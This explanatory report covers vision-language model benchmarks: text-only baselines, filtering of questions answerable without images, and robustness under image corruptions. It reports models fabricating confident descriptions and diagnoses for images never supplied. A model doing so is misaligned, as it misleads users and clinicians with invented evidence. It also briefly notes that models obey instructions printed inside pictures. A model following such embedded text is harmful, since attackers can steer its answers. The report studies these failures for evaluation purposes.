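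A no-image score at the guessing level suggests, but does not prove, that the questions require the image. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test on first-person video, gave 1,017 four-option questions to the text-only model Qwen3-8B, which scored 23.8%, against the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen3-8B therefore found no useful cues in the text, but a different model, or one trained on similar questions, might.

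Randomly reordering the answer options on every run keeps a model from gaining accuracy by favouring a position. If C is correct more often than chance and a model tends to pick C, its no-image accuracy rises for a reason unrelated to the content. With shuffling, a model that always picks C scores at chance. Shuffling doesn't help when an option's wording reveals that it is correct, because the wording moves with the option.

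Repeating the shuffled questions also helps separate luck from text cues on individual items. A model that guesses on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right on one try, but only about a 3% chance of being right on at least five tries out of eight.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A vision-language model may answer as if it can see an image when it has not been given one. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, number plates and newspapers, and sent them to models with no image attached. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342". When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart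 muscle. The researchers call these replies mirages. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate to 90–100% for most models.

They also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without attaching any image, 200 times for each kind. The model reported diseases more often than normal findings, and its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. They told the model in those prompts that one image was attached, so the experiment resembles a failed upload more than a test of whether a model notices a missing image unprompted.

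Asadi and colleagues defined a model's mirage score on a benchmark as its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Four frontier models averaged 70% to 80% over six benchmarks, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. Lucky guesses account for part of these scores. A model that learns nothing from the text still gets 25% of four-option questions right by guessing, so if it scores 50% with images, its mirage score is 50%.

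Their own counts for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, contradict their further claim that no-image accuracy exceeded visual gain for every model on every benchmark. The model answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.1%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them, a visual gain of 36.7 points. The general finding that models keep much of their score without images still holds.

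Their most striking result comes from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier models and surpassed radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described X-ray findings. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. It probably learned regularities in how the questions and options were written. The radiologists had no such training, so the result is weak evidence about their skill and mainly shows that the questions are a poor test of reading X-rays.

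### Guessing openly and assuming an image

Benchmark designers often check whether questions can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without mentioning it. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, scores were higher without the instruction in 23 subject categories, higher with it in 5, and equal in 2.

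Their explanation is that a model answering as if an image were present can exploit hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. They acknowledge that they inferred this from scores and did not observe the mechanism. The instruction to guess also asked the model to give reasons, which may itself have affected the answers. Whatever the cause, a no-image score depends on the prompt, and a prompt that openly asks for a guess can underestimate how much the text gives away. Differences in set-up may also explain why *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports a score of 41.4% for Gemini-1.5-Pro on VideoMME without video, when the benchmark's creators had reported less than 15%.

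Refusals also complicate the comparison, because accuracy counts them as errors even when they are justified. If a model declines every question when the image is removed, its visual gain equals its clean accuracy, even if it could have answered half of the questions from the text. The designer should report no-image accuracy together with how often the model declined or returned nothing.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) suggests two ways a model may answer without an image. It may answer directly from the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that does not exist and answer from that. The second would be harder to prevent by rewording questions. As evidence, the paper reports that classifiers applied to a model's internal activations detected mirage-like replies more easily on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark with short questions, than on two benchmarks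 with richer text. The paper presents the two-way explanation as a hypothesis, and the difference between benchmarks could have other causes.

They also measured how much a question's text helps a model, using the change in the log-probability of the correct answer $a^*$ when the real question $Q$ replaces a bare "What is the answer?", written $Q_\emptyset$:

$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q)=\log p(a^*\mid Q)-\log p(a^*\mid Q_\emptyset)$$

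For a small model, Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the right answer less likely. Yet models often gave nearly the same reply to VQA-RAD questions with and without the image. In 98% of those cases, GPT-5-mini had judged that a person could not answer the question without the image. Reading the questions is therefore not enough to find the ones a model will answer without the image.

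### Removing the questions that models answer blind

B-Clean, the remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose, works on an existing benchmark:

1. Run every model in the comparison without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
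4. Run all the models with images on the remaining questions.

They applied it, without the optional step, to three models and three benchmarks. It kept 428 of 1,730 questions in a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM (a test for medical experts), and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
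| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

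After cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but they differ by only about 5 questions on the first and 10 on the second, too few to establish a new order. Asadi and colleagues nonetheless take the swap as a sign that models answering without the image had distorted the original rankings. On MicroVQA, where each question has five options, all three models end up close to the 20% expected from guessing. The text of the remaining questions may point to a wrong answer, or the questions may be hard or faulty.

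Much of the removal could also be luck. If $n$ models guess independently among $k$ options, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n}$$

If three models guess at random, the chance that at least one answers a question correctly is 49% with five options and 58% with four. B-Clean removed between 74% and 77% of the questions, so guessing alone could account for well over half of what it removed. The rule removes a larger number of sound questions as the designer compares more models.

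Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, using two open models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Scout) and three proprietary ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). At least one model was right without the image on 2,190 questions, or 46.1%. The researchers then compared the results for each question format with those expected from pure guessing.

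| Question format | At least one model right without the image | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes/no | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Other open-ended | 17.5% | No guessing level |

The first two rows are weak evidence about text cues, because guessing would have flagged even more questions. The observed rates are lower partly because models declined to answer or returned nothing. GPT-5.5 gave empty replies to 79% of the questions without images, and a limit on output length cut off long answers. The models averaged only 10% on MMMU-Pro with images, far below their scores in the B-Clean experiment, which suggests that these problems distorted the results.

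The open-ended row is more informative because lucky guesses rarely produce an exact figure or name. The benchmarks also differed widely. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, the rule flagged 8% of questions, and images raised average accuracy by 77 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, images raised average accuracy by about 1 point.

### Questions written to need the image

A benchmark designer can write new questions instead of removing existing ones. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Three drew on the original question or on smaller questions about visible details. For the fourth, called "Vision-Grounded", Gemini received only the image. Because the images stay the same, changes in accuracy must come from the questions.

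All eleven models did worst on the Vision-Grounded questions. Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% on the original questions to 10.0%, and Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% to 42.0%, which was still the highest score of any model. The new questions were also harder, so this drop does not by itself show that models had been relying on text. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini had written for the new questions, compared with 12% to 22% for the other versions.

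The no-image run is better evidence. Six of the smaller open models got only 1% to 9% right without images. On the original questions, which came from widely used benchmarks, their accuracy fell from between 40% and 69% to between 5% and 9%. So most of what these models got right depended on the image, a more favourable result than the paper's title suggests. All the answers were free-form rather than multiple-choice, which may explain much of the contrast with the 40% to 50% that frontier models reach on multiple-choice tests. But Singla and colleagues did not run the proprietary models without images, and those models may be able to answer more questions without them.

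### Keeping the questions but labelling them

Filtering has a drawback even when it works as intended. If a model answers "a mug" without the kitchen photograph, B-Clean removes the question, even though a model that uses the photograph would give the same answer. The remaining benchmark consists mostly of pictures that contradict expectations, unlike most pictures that people give VLMs. Filtering also removes sound questions that combine an image with specialist knowledge. For example, a patient's history may point strongly to one diagnosis, but a doctor would still want to check the scan.

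The result also depends on which models do the filtering. When Ahmed and colleagues left out one of their five models at a time, the flagged share ranged from 38.3% to 45.6%. Asadi and colleagues accept that B-Clean supports comparisons only among the models used for cleaning. *DatBench* (2026) uses a less sensitive rule, with 27 models and higher thresholds for multiple-choice questions to allow for guessing. *ASTERISM* (2026) instead tests whether the question text settles the answer. Across 19 benchmarks, mostly for tasks with several images, the question alone settled 3.0% of 32,688 items, and a single image settled another 21.2%. The 3.0% is not directly comparable with the 46.1% from Ahmed and colleagues because the benchmarks differ, but requiring the text to settle the answer is clearly a much stricter standard than requiring at least one model to answer correctly.

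Filters also become less effective over time. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer, yet the three models in the B-Clean experiment got 45% to 50% right without images. On VideoMME, *Watch Before You Answer* found that no-image accuracy rose from 53.3% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 58.2% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. But Gemini-3-Pro did worse without images than Gemini-2.5-Pro on all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues cleaned. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found more encouraging results for MMStar, another filtered benchmark. Models were exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 20.2% of questions, but 17.0% of questions still tied when the researchers replaced the image-free answers with unrelated ones, so most of the ties were coincidental.

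Keeping every question and labeling it is safer. The designer can repeat both conditions several times with shuffled answer options, publish the four-way table for each model, and report results separately for questions that models often answer correctly without the image. The full set still represents ordinary use, and later researchers can redo the labels with newer models.

A robustness test would naturally use the questions in group $b$, because the model got them right only with the image. But if a model guesses on four-option questions, about 19% of them will fall into this group by luck, and the model will get most of those wrong on the next run even without blur. The designer should therefore choose the questions from one set of runs and measure clean accuracy on them again in a fresh run, so that these errors are not attributed to the blur.

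## Choosing image changes for a robustness test

A robustness test takes questions whose answers depend on an image and asks them again after changing the image in a way that should leave the answers intact. The result depends heavily on the change chosen. Saxena and colleagues found that cutting a picture's brightness to a tenth lowered the average MMBench score of nine VLMs by 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest glass blur lowered it by 8.1. A test built around poor lighting would therefore have made these models look much more robust than one built around glass blur.

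### From the place of use to a list of changes

The best starting point is a sample of images from the place where the model will be used. An office that reads invoices from phone photographs will see shadows, tilted pages, motion blur and heavy compression, but no snow. By measuring how often each fault occurs and how bad it gets, the designer can decide which changes to test and how strong to make them.

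Designers don't always have such a sample. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, instead had GPT-4o choose relevant corruptions from a list, based on a description of the setting. They did this ten times for each of six settings and kept the majority choices. GPT-4o consistently picked brightness, contrast and rotation across settings, and it added clouds for satellite images and grid distortion for factory inspection. They compared these choices with short lists of obviously suitable and unsuitable corruptions, not with damaged images from the field. The method therefore gives a sensible first list, but no evidence that those corruptions will occur in use.

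Many designers follow ImageNet-C when choosing corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four families: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as compression. They applied each corruption at five strengths, which gives 75 damaged versions of every test picture. Testers can then see which kinds of damage lower a model's accuracy and how quickly it falls as the damage gets stronger.

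### Setting the strength

A severity label is clear only within one corruption. A designer can make each level of blur stronger than the last, but "severe" blur and "severe" darkness are equally severe only if someone has calibrated them against each other. Saxena and colleagues reused ImageNet-C's corruption types but chose their own three levels, ordered by how strong the damage looks. Their comparison of mild glass blur with severe darkness shows that the labels predict difficulty poorly across corruptions, but not how the two would compare at levels people found equally disturbing.

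Many of the strengths are also set in pixels, regardless of image size. The severe Gaussian blur has a radius of 2.5 pixels, which could erase small print in a 400-pixel thumbnail but would hardly show in a 4,000-pixel photograph, especially if the model shrinks the photograph before encoding it. A designer can avoid this inconsistency by scaling the change to the image and inspecting the result at the size the model receives.

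The sample from deployment can help in choosing the levels by showing which strengths are common and which are rare. People should still be able to answer at the strongest level, because a stronger change would remove the evidence needed to answer.

### Combinations, random seeds and fixed text

Real photographs often have several faults at once. A picture taken at dusk may be dark, noisy, blurred by a moving hand and then compressed by a messaging app. Testing every combination is impractical because 42 corruptions at three strengths give 7,749 pairs alone. Results from single changes are also easier to interpret because the designer knows which change caused a drop in performance. A reasonable plan is to test each change separately and add a few combinations that occur in deployment, applied in the order a camera and an app would apply them.

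Noise, rain and random blocks differ each time the program draws them, so the designer has to fix a random seed, the number that determines the draw. Saxena and colleagues computed a seed for each question from its position in the dataset, so every model saw the same noise on a given picture, but the noise varied between pictures. They conclude that any irregular results reflect true model behaviour because the draws were fixed. But a fixed seed only makes a result repeatable, and another draw might spoil different questions. Repeating the random changes with several seeds would show how much the score varies.

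The question, options and instructions should stay the same for the clean and the changed picture. If the options change order between the two, a model's tendency to pick option C can look like an effect of blur. The order can still vary between repeated runs, as long as both versions of a question use the same order within each run. Saxena and colleagues kept all the text fixed, asked for only the letter of the answer, and turned off random sampling for the nine models in their main comparison.

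### What 133 changes did to the same questions

Saxena and colleagues built VLM-RobustBench this way and tested 11 open models on it. Nine answered directly: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5, two of Molmo2, and Gemma-3-12B. The study reports results separately for the other two, which are Qwen3-VL "Thinking" models that write out their reasoning before answering. A later version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same headline drops.

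The benchmark has 42 corruptions, each at three strengths, and 7 on/off changes, for a total of 133 settings. It includes the families from ImageNet-C as well as geometric distortions, blocked areas, colour changes, resizing, and additions such as watermarks and borders. The on/off changes include flips, greyscale and colour inversion. To keep the evaluation manageable, the researchers sampled a fifth of each dataset, balanced across its categories, which gave 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

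The MMMU-Pro scores may come from fewer than 532 questions. The published accuracies include 31.5% and 40.7%, and no whole number of correct answers out of 532 rounds to either figure. All nine models' accuracies fit a total of 324. If that is the real number, one percentage point on MMMU-Pro is about three questions.

Most mild corruptions had little effect. On MMBench, between 64% and 91% of them lowered a model's score by no more than one point. A few caused large drops, as the average losses for two model families show.

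| Points lost on MMBench | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, severe | InternVL3.5, mild | InternVL3.5, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the picture) | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion (warping it like rubber) | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise (speckle, as in low light) | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
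| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Severe upsampling lowered MMBench scores more than any other change for every model, from 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B to 33.9 for Molmo2-8B. Severe elastic distortion lowered scores by up to 28.8 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3 points on average, and of the 42 severe corruptions, only upsampling, elastic distortion and zoom blur were clearly more harmful than that. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points and mirroring the picture by 6.9.

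The model families failed worst on the same image changes but differed on the others. Under severe shot noise, Gemma and InternVL lost more than 12 points, while Qwen and Molmo lost between 5 and 6. Model size was a poor predictor of robustness. Qwen3-VL-4B and the much larger Qwen3-VL-30B each lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in 3.8% of the settings, compared with 9.0% for InternVL3.5-14B. The test included only one Gemma model, so the rest of the family may not share its weaknesses.

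Reasoning before answering did not make up for the lost evidence. Under severe upsampling, the two Thinking models lost about 30 points on MMBench, about as much as the other models. On MMMU-Pro their worst losses were 19.1 and 23.1 points, compared with 7.4 and 9.0 for the models of the same size that answer directly. The Thinking models had much higher clean scores on MMMU-Pro, so their scores had more room to drop.

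Stronger corruption did not always reduce accuracy more. For each combination of model and corruption, Saxena and colleagues checked whether the accuracy loss ever shrank from one strength to the next. It did in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. These rates probably overstate the effect, because a difference of a single question counts as a reversal and most losses at mild strengths were tiny. The reversal for glass blur is more convincing, since the losses are large and both model families in the table show it.

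### Why resizing and glass blur might do so much harm

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how vision encoders split a picture into patches. Glass blur and elastic distortion move pixels within and between patches, and resizing fills in new pixels by interpolation. Either kind of change could produce patches unlike those the encoder saw in training, but darkening a picture leaves every edge where it was. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis and did not test it.

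Koddenbrock and colleagues compared encoders with different patch sizes and input resolutions. Smaller patches and higher resolution sometimes improved robustness, but the effect varied between settings. They tested CLIP and similar models, which match a picture to a list of labels instead of writing answers. Their mixed result therefore neither confirms nor rules out the patch explanation for VLMs.

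The increase in harm at the mildest glass blur may have a simpler cause. Glass blur programs usually swap neighbouring pixels and smooth the picture. The published settings for the three strengths differ only in the amount of smoothing. If the pixel swaps stayed the same, the extra smoothing at higher strengths may have hidden some of the jagged edges the swaps created. This is conjecture too, but a designer could test it by varying the swaps and the smoothing separately.

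There is better evidence that a model's own resizing matters. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shrank pictures to 90% of their size. This changed 8% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 2% from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which limits every picture to 336 by 336 pixels. When they padded the shrunken pictures back to their original size, LLaVA's rate rose to 5% and Qwen's stayed at 8%. LLaVA's resizing seems to have undone much of the plain shrinking, but it could not undo the padding, which left the scene filling less of the frame. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that resizing caused the difference.

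Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal features can also help show where the information disappears. *Response Wide Shut?* trained such classifiers on several older VLMs. On clean pictures of dogs, a classifier identified the breed from LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder 92% of the time and from the connector's output 89% of the time, but the model's written answers were right only 20% of the time. The same method could test the patch hypothesis. If a classifier can still identify the answer from the encoder's features after glass blur, but the VLM gets it wrong, the encoder has not lost the evidence and the fault is in a later part of the model.

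### Changes that alter the right answer

Some of the large losses may not be failures of robustness. Suppose a question about the kitchen photograph is "Which side of the kettle is the mug on?" and the designer mirrors the picture. A model that reads the mirrored picture correctly will give the opposite answer, and the benchmark will mark it wrong. Mirroring also makes printed words hard to read. Turning the picture upside down reverses the correct answers to questions about what is above or below in the frame, and inverting the colours turns a white mug black, which changes the correct answer to a question about its colour.

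Saxena and colleagues report no step that excluded questions about left/right, up/down or colour. Their losses for flips and inversion therefore mix real failures with answers that are correct for the changed picture but marked wrong, and the averages don't separate the two. Several graded corruptions have the same problem. Shifting the hues changes colours, and a block over the centre of the picture may hide the object the question asks about. The MMBench category with the largest average loss was image style, and heavy distortion could itself change a picture's apparent style.

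Upsampling produced the largest losses, so it needs a closer look. The severe setting enlarges the picture six times, but the paper does not say whether the program then crops it. Cropping back to the original size would leave only 1/36 of the scene and remove the evidence for most questions. Without cropping, the picture would still show everything, and a loss of 30 points would indicate a serious defect in how models handle large images. A designer who reuses this change should inspect the altered images before running any model.

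Rosenfeld and colleagues tested rotation more carefully. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 pick out the questions whose answers depend on orientation, such as which way a turtle faces, and then rotated the pictures in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to those questions changed more often, as they should. But a considerable number of answers also changed for questions where orientation is irrelevant, such as whether a man wears a grey suit. Those changes are much stronger evidence of a weakness than an average for upside-down pictures that doesn't separate the two kinds of question.

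A designer can reasonably leave affected questions out for that change, rewrite their reference answers, or report them separately. Rewriting the answer makes the item test whether the model follows an evidence-replacing change, so its result should not go into the robustness score.

### Checking each strength with people

Neither study reports asking people whether they could still answer the questions after the pictures were changed. Testers can also use the blind check described earlier to limit how strong the changes are. In that check, people see only the changed picture and the question, and may reply "can't tell".

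The designer can begin with the strongest level of each change to keep the work manageable. A benchmark like VLM-RobustBench has 42 severe corruptions and 7 on/off changes, so the check takes 7,350 answers if three people answer 50 questions for each. Nobody should see two versions of the same picture, because a clear version reveals the answer to a damaged one. Another group should answer the clean versions, since people also make mistakes on those.

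If people do as well on the damaged pictures as on the clean ones, the designer can keep that strength and assume that weaker levels are safe too, though glass blur is a reason to check some of them. If people do clearly worse, the designer should lower the strength and repeat the check, or keep only the questions that people could still answer. Even if the evidence survives in all 50 questions, it could still be missing in up to about 6% of the full set, so dense documents and small objects need a larger sample.

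### When damaged pictures raise the score

Some models appear to answer more accurately when pictures are degraded, which Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) call the visual quality paradox in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They applied noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog to the pictures in several benchmarks. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with figures, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 23.3% on clean pictures to an average of 24.4% on degraded ones. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B rose from 26.5% to an average of 28.0%, and to 30.7% with fog.

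The gains did not extend to a stronger model or to tasks that need fine detail. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.6% on clean MathVista pictures and averaged 57.0% on the changed ones. None of the five changes raised its score on any benchmark in the main comparison. On TextVQA, where the model has to read words in photographs, all three models lost accuracy under every change, and defocus blur cut Qwen's score from 77.9% to 54.2%.

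Xing and colleagues suggest that damaging a picture makes a model focus on the parts that matter. They measured LLaVA-1.5's attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the answer) over pictures from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and found that it generally became more concentrated as the damage increased. But more concentrated attention evidently did not ensure better answers, since the same model's accuracy on ScienceQA's picture questions rose slightly under noise and blur and fell under snow and fog, for a small net loss.

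Chance and weak use of the image explain much of this at least as well. A model that gets about a quarter of MathVista right may be guessing on many questions. In that case, damaging the image spoils few answers that relied on it and can turn some wrong guesses into right ones. If the researchers used MathVista's usual 1,000-question test set, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than LLaVA-1.5's average gain. The 4.2-point gain under fog is harder to dismiss, but it is the largest of ten comparisons on MathVista for the two LLaVA models, and the main results include no confidence intervals.

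Saxena and colleagues found a similar pattern but drew a more cautious conclusion. Qwen3-VL-4B, which gained little from the images in MMMU-Pro, scored higher on altered images than on clean ones in 74% of the 133 settings. Averaged over the nine models, no single change raised scores by as much as half a point, and the researchers note that these gains may be noise.

Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the damaged pictures with image-restoration software, and often found no benefit. Some of those results look like technical faults. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored at least 75% on ScienceQA's picture questions with the damaged pictures, but exactly 0% with the restored ones, for all five kinds of damage. It seems more likely that the test failed to load the pictures or read the answers than that the model could not use any restored image.

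When an image change raises the score, a designer should report the gain rather than record it as "no loss". If mild damage often raises the score by a point, a one-point loss also means little.

### Small shifts and new wordings

A robustness test can also include changes that, unlike blur and noise, destroy almost no detail. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 versions of each picture. For each version, they shifted the picture sideways by 4 to 16 pixels (wrapping the strip that left one edge around to the other), added or cropped thin borders, shrank it slightly, rotated it by 30 degrees, or printed a short text over it. In one example, a shift of two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from yes to no on whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies.

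On NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs, a single change altered between 4% and 9% of answers, depending on the model. At least one of the 27 changes altered the answer for 23% of pictures with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 52% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. These figures are higher partly because each picture was tested with 27 changes. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single change altered 7% of answers. If the changes acted independently, at least one would alter the answer for 86% of pictures, but the actual figure was 36%. The changes therefore tend to affect answers to the same questions, probably ones where the model's confidence was already low.

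These rates measure consistency, not correctness, but stable answers were more often correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 79% of all the questions right, and 91% of those on which its answer stayed the same under every change to the picture and the wording.

To test changes in wording, the researchers had a language model write ten rephrasings of each question and translate it into 11 languages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the same answer across all the rephrasings for 67% of questions and across all the translations for 61%. The researchers changed the wording and the image separately, and a designer should do the same, because otherwise there is no way to tell which change caused an error.

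People need to check rephrased questions, just as they check pictures. "Are there two butterflies?" and "Are there exactly two butterflies?" look equivalent, but they may have different answers for a picture of three butterflies. Language models that write ten versions of a question can easily introduce such differences.

Several of the printed texts were instructions, such as "Answer 'No'", so they differ in kind from changes such as sideways shifts. For 92% of the 560 pictures tested, at least one of these texts changed GPT-4o's answer, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sideways shifts changed GPT-4o's answer on 19% of the pictures and Gemini's on 17%. Obeying words printed in a photograph is a serious weakness, and the researchers point out that attackers could exploit it. Averaging its effect with that of a four-pixel shift would hide both results.

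Adversarial attacks and natural corruption need separate tests. Fog, noise and compression occur regardless of the model, so a test designer can sample them and estimate how often they cause errors. An attacker chooses an adversarial change because it makes the model fail, and the change may be too small for a person to notice. Even the worst of 133 fixed corruptions is not a true worst case, because nobody searched for the change that would most harm a particular model's performance on a particular picture. A good score on natural corruptions is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from attackers, and a model that fails under attack may still handle ordinary bad photographs well.

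## Scoring robustness apart from clean accuracy

A robustness test produces one accuracy for the clean images and one for each type of change at each strength. A designer can combine these numbers in several ways, and the choice can reverse a ranking. When Sui and colleagues tested 13 models, Qwen2.5-VL answered the most questions correctly on corrupted images but also lost the most accuracy, so it ranks first on one score and last on the other.

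### What each score rewards

In the table, $C$ is clean accuracy, $P_j$ is accuracy under condition $j$ (one change at one strength), $P$ is the average over all conditions, and $V$ is visual gain.

| Score | Formula | What gives a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed accuracy | $P$ | Being right on altered images, including by being a strong model to begin with |
| Absolute drop | $C-P$ | Losing few points, or having few to lose |
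| Retention | $P/C$ | Losing a small share of clean accuracy |
| Consistency | Share of answers that stay the same | Stable answers, right or wrong |
| Worst-case drop | $\max_j\,(C-P_j)$ | Having no condition with a large loss |
| Relative corruption error | $(C-P)/V$ | Losing little of what the image contributes |
| Effective robustness | $P-\beta(C)$ | Beating the perturbed accuracy $\beta(C)$ that clean accuracy predicts |

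Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right on clean images and 81 on blurred ones, while another gets 50 and then 45. The first model is better by perturbed accuracy, the second is better by absolute drop (5 points against 9), and they tie on retention because each keeps 90% of its clean accuracy.

Worst-case drop depends on how many conditions the designer runs, because adding a condition can increase it but never reduce it. The worst of 133 conditions is therefore not comparable with the worst of 15. Saxena and colleagues also report a severe-failure rate, the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. One unlucky condition affects that rate much less.

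They also compute mean corruption error, a score from ImageNet-C. It divides a model's errors on each type of corruption by those of a reference model, then averages the ratios. The score is close to perturbed accuracy on another scale. On MMBench, the two models with the highest clean accuracy also had the lowest corruption errors, and the three with the lowest clean accuracy had the highest.

### Why better models tend to lose more

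Absolute drop contains clean accuracy, so the two are likely to be correlated even if strong models are no more fragile than weak ones. Across a group of models,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(C,\,C-P)=\mathrm{Var}(C)-\mathrm{Cov}(C,P)$$

Across models, clean accuracy $C$ correlates positively with the drop in accuracy under perturbation, $C-P$, unless perturbed accuracy $P$ rises on average by at least one point for every point of clean accuracy. If a blur makes every model lose a tenth of its correct answers, then $P=0.9C$ and the drop is $0.1C$. The correlation is then exactly 1, even though the blur harms every model in the same proportion. A corruption so strong that every model guesses also gives a correlation of 1, because the drop is then clean accuracy minus a constant.

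Retention removes this effect when a model's correct answers all come from knowledge. In multiple choice, some are lucky guesses, and a blur can't lower the average success of blind guessing. If a change ruins a share $\lambda$ of the answers a model knows, and it guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest, then

$$P-\frac1k=(1-\lambda)\left(C-\frac1k\right)$$

Suppose each question has four options and a perturbation forces models to guess on a fifth of the questions they could previously answer. A model with 85% clean accuracy falls to 73%, retaining 86% of its original score, while a model with 40% falls to 37%, retaining 92.5%. The weaker model looks more robust only because guesses make up more of its score. Subtracting $1/k$ from both accuracies before dividing, where $k$ is the number of options, gives 80% for both models, which is the correct share of known answers retained under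 these assumptions.

### Thirteen models on the same corrupted questions

Sui and colleagues' benchmark, Bench-C, shows how much these adjustments matter. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and ran three small models on corrupted versions of each question. They kept the 1,750 questions for which all three models changed their answer at least once as some corruption grew stronger. From these they chose 849, favouring questions with more varied answers and with pictures or wording unlike those already chosen.

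The researchers applied 19 kinds of corruption to each picture at five strengths, producing 80,655 corrupted versions. The corruptions cover lighting and colour, blur, noise, weather and digital faults. The researchers chose questions that were sensitive to corruption, so the losses are larger than a random sample would show, and they say the results do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They also do not report checking whether people could still answer the questions at the strongest levels, so some losses may reflect information missing from the pictures.

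The fourth column below applies the correction for guessing to the published accuracies, assuming four options per question.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop (points) | Retention | Retention corrected for guessing | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 11.5 | 82.8% | 72% | 75.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0% | 9.6 | 84.8% | 75% | 77.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 60.4% | 9.8 | 83.7% | 72% | 75.9% |
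| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 59.4% | 8.9 | 85.0% | 74% | 79.8% |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0% | 6.3 | 89.2% | 81% | 75.7% |
| Molmo | 56.5% | 7.2 | 87.3% | 77% | 78.8% |
| Idefics3 | 56.1% | 9.4 | 83.2% | 70% | 70.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5% | 4.9 | 89.4% | 77% | 80.0% |
| Eagle-X5 | 45.1% | 6.9 | 84.8% | 66% | 74.3% |
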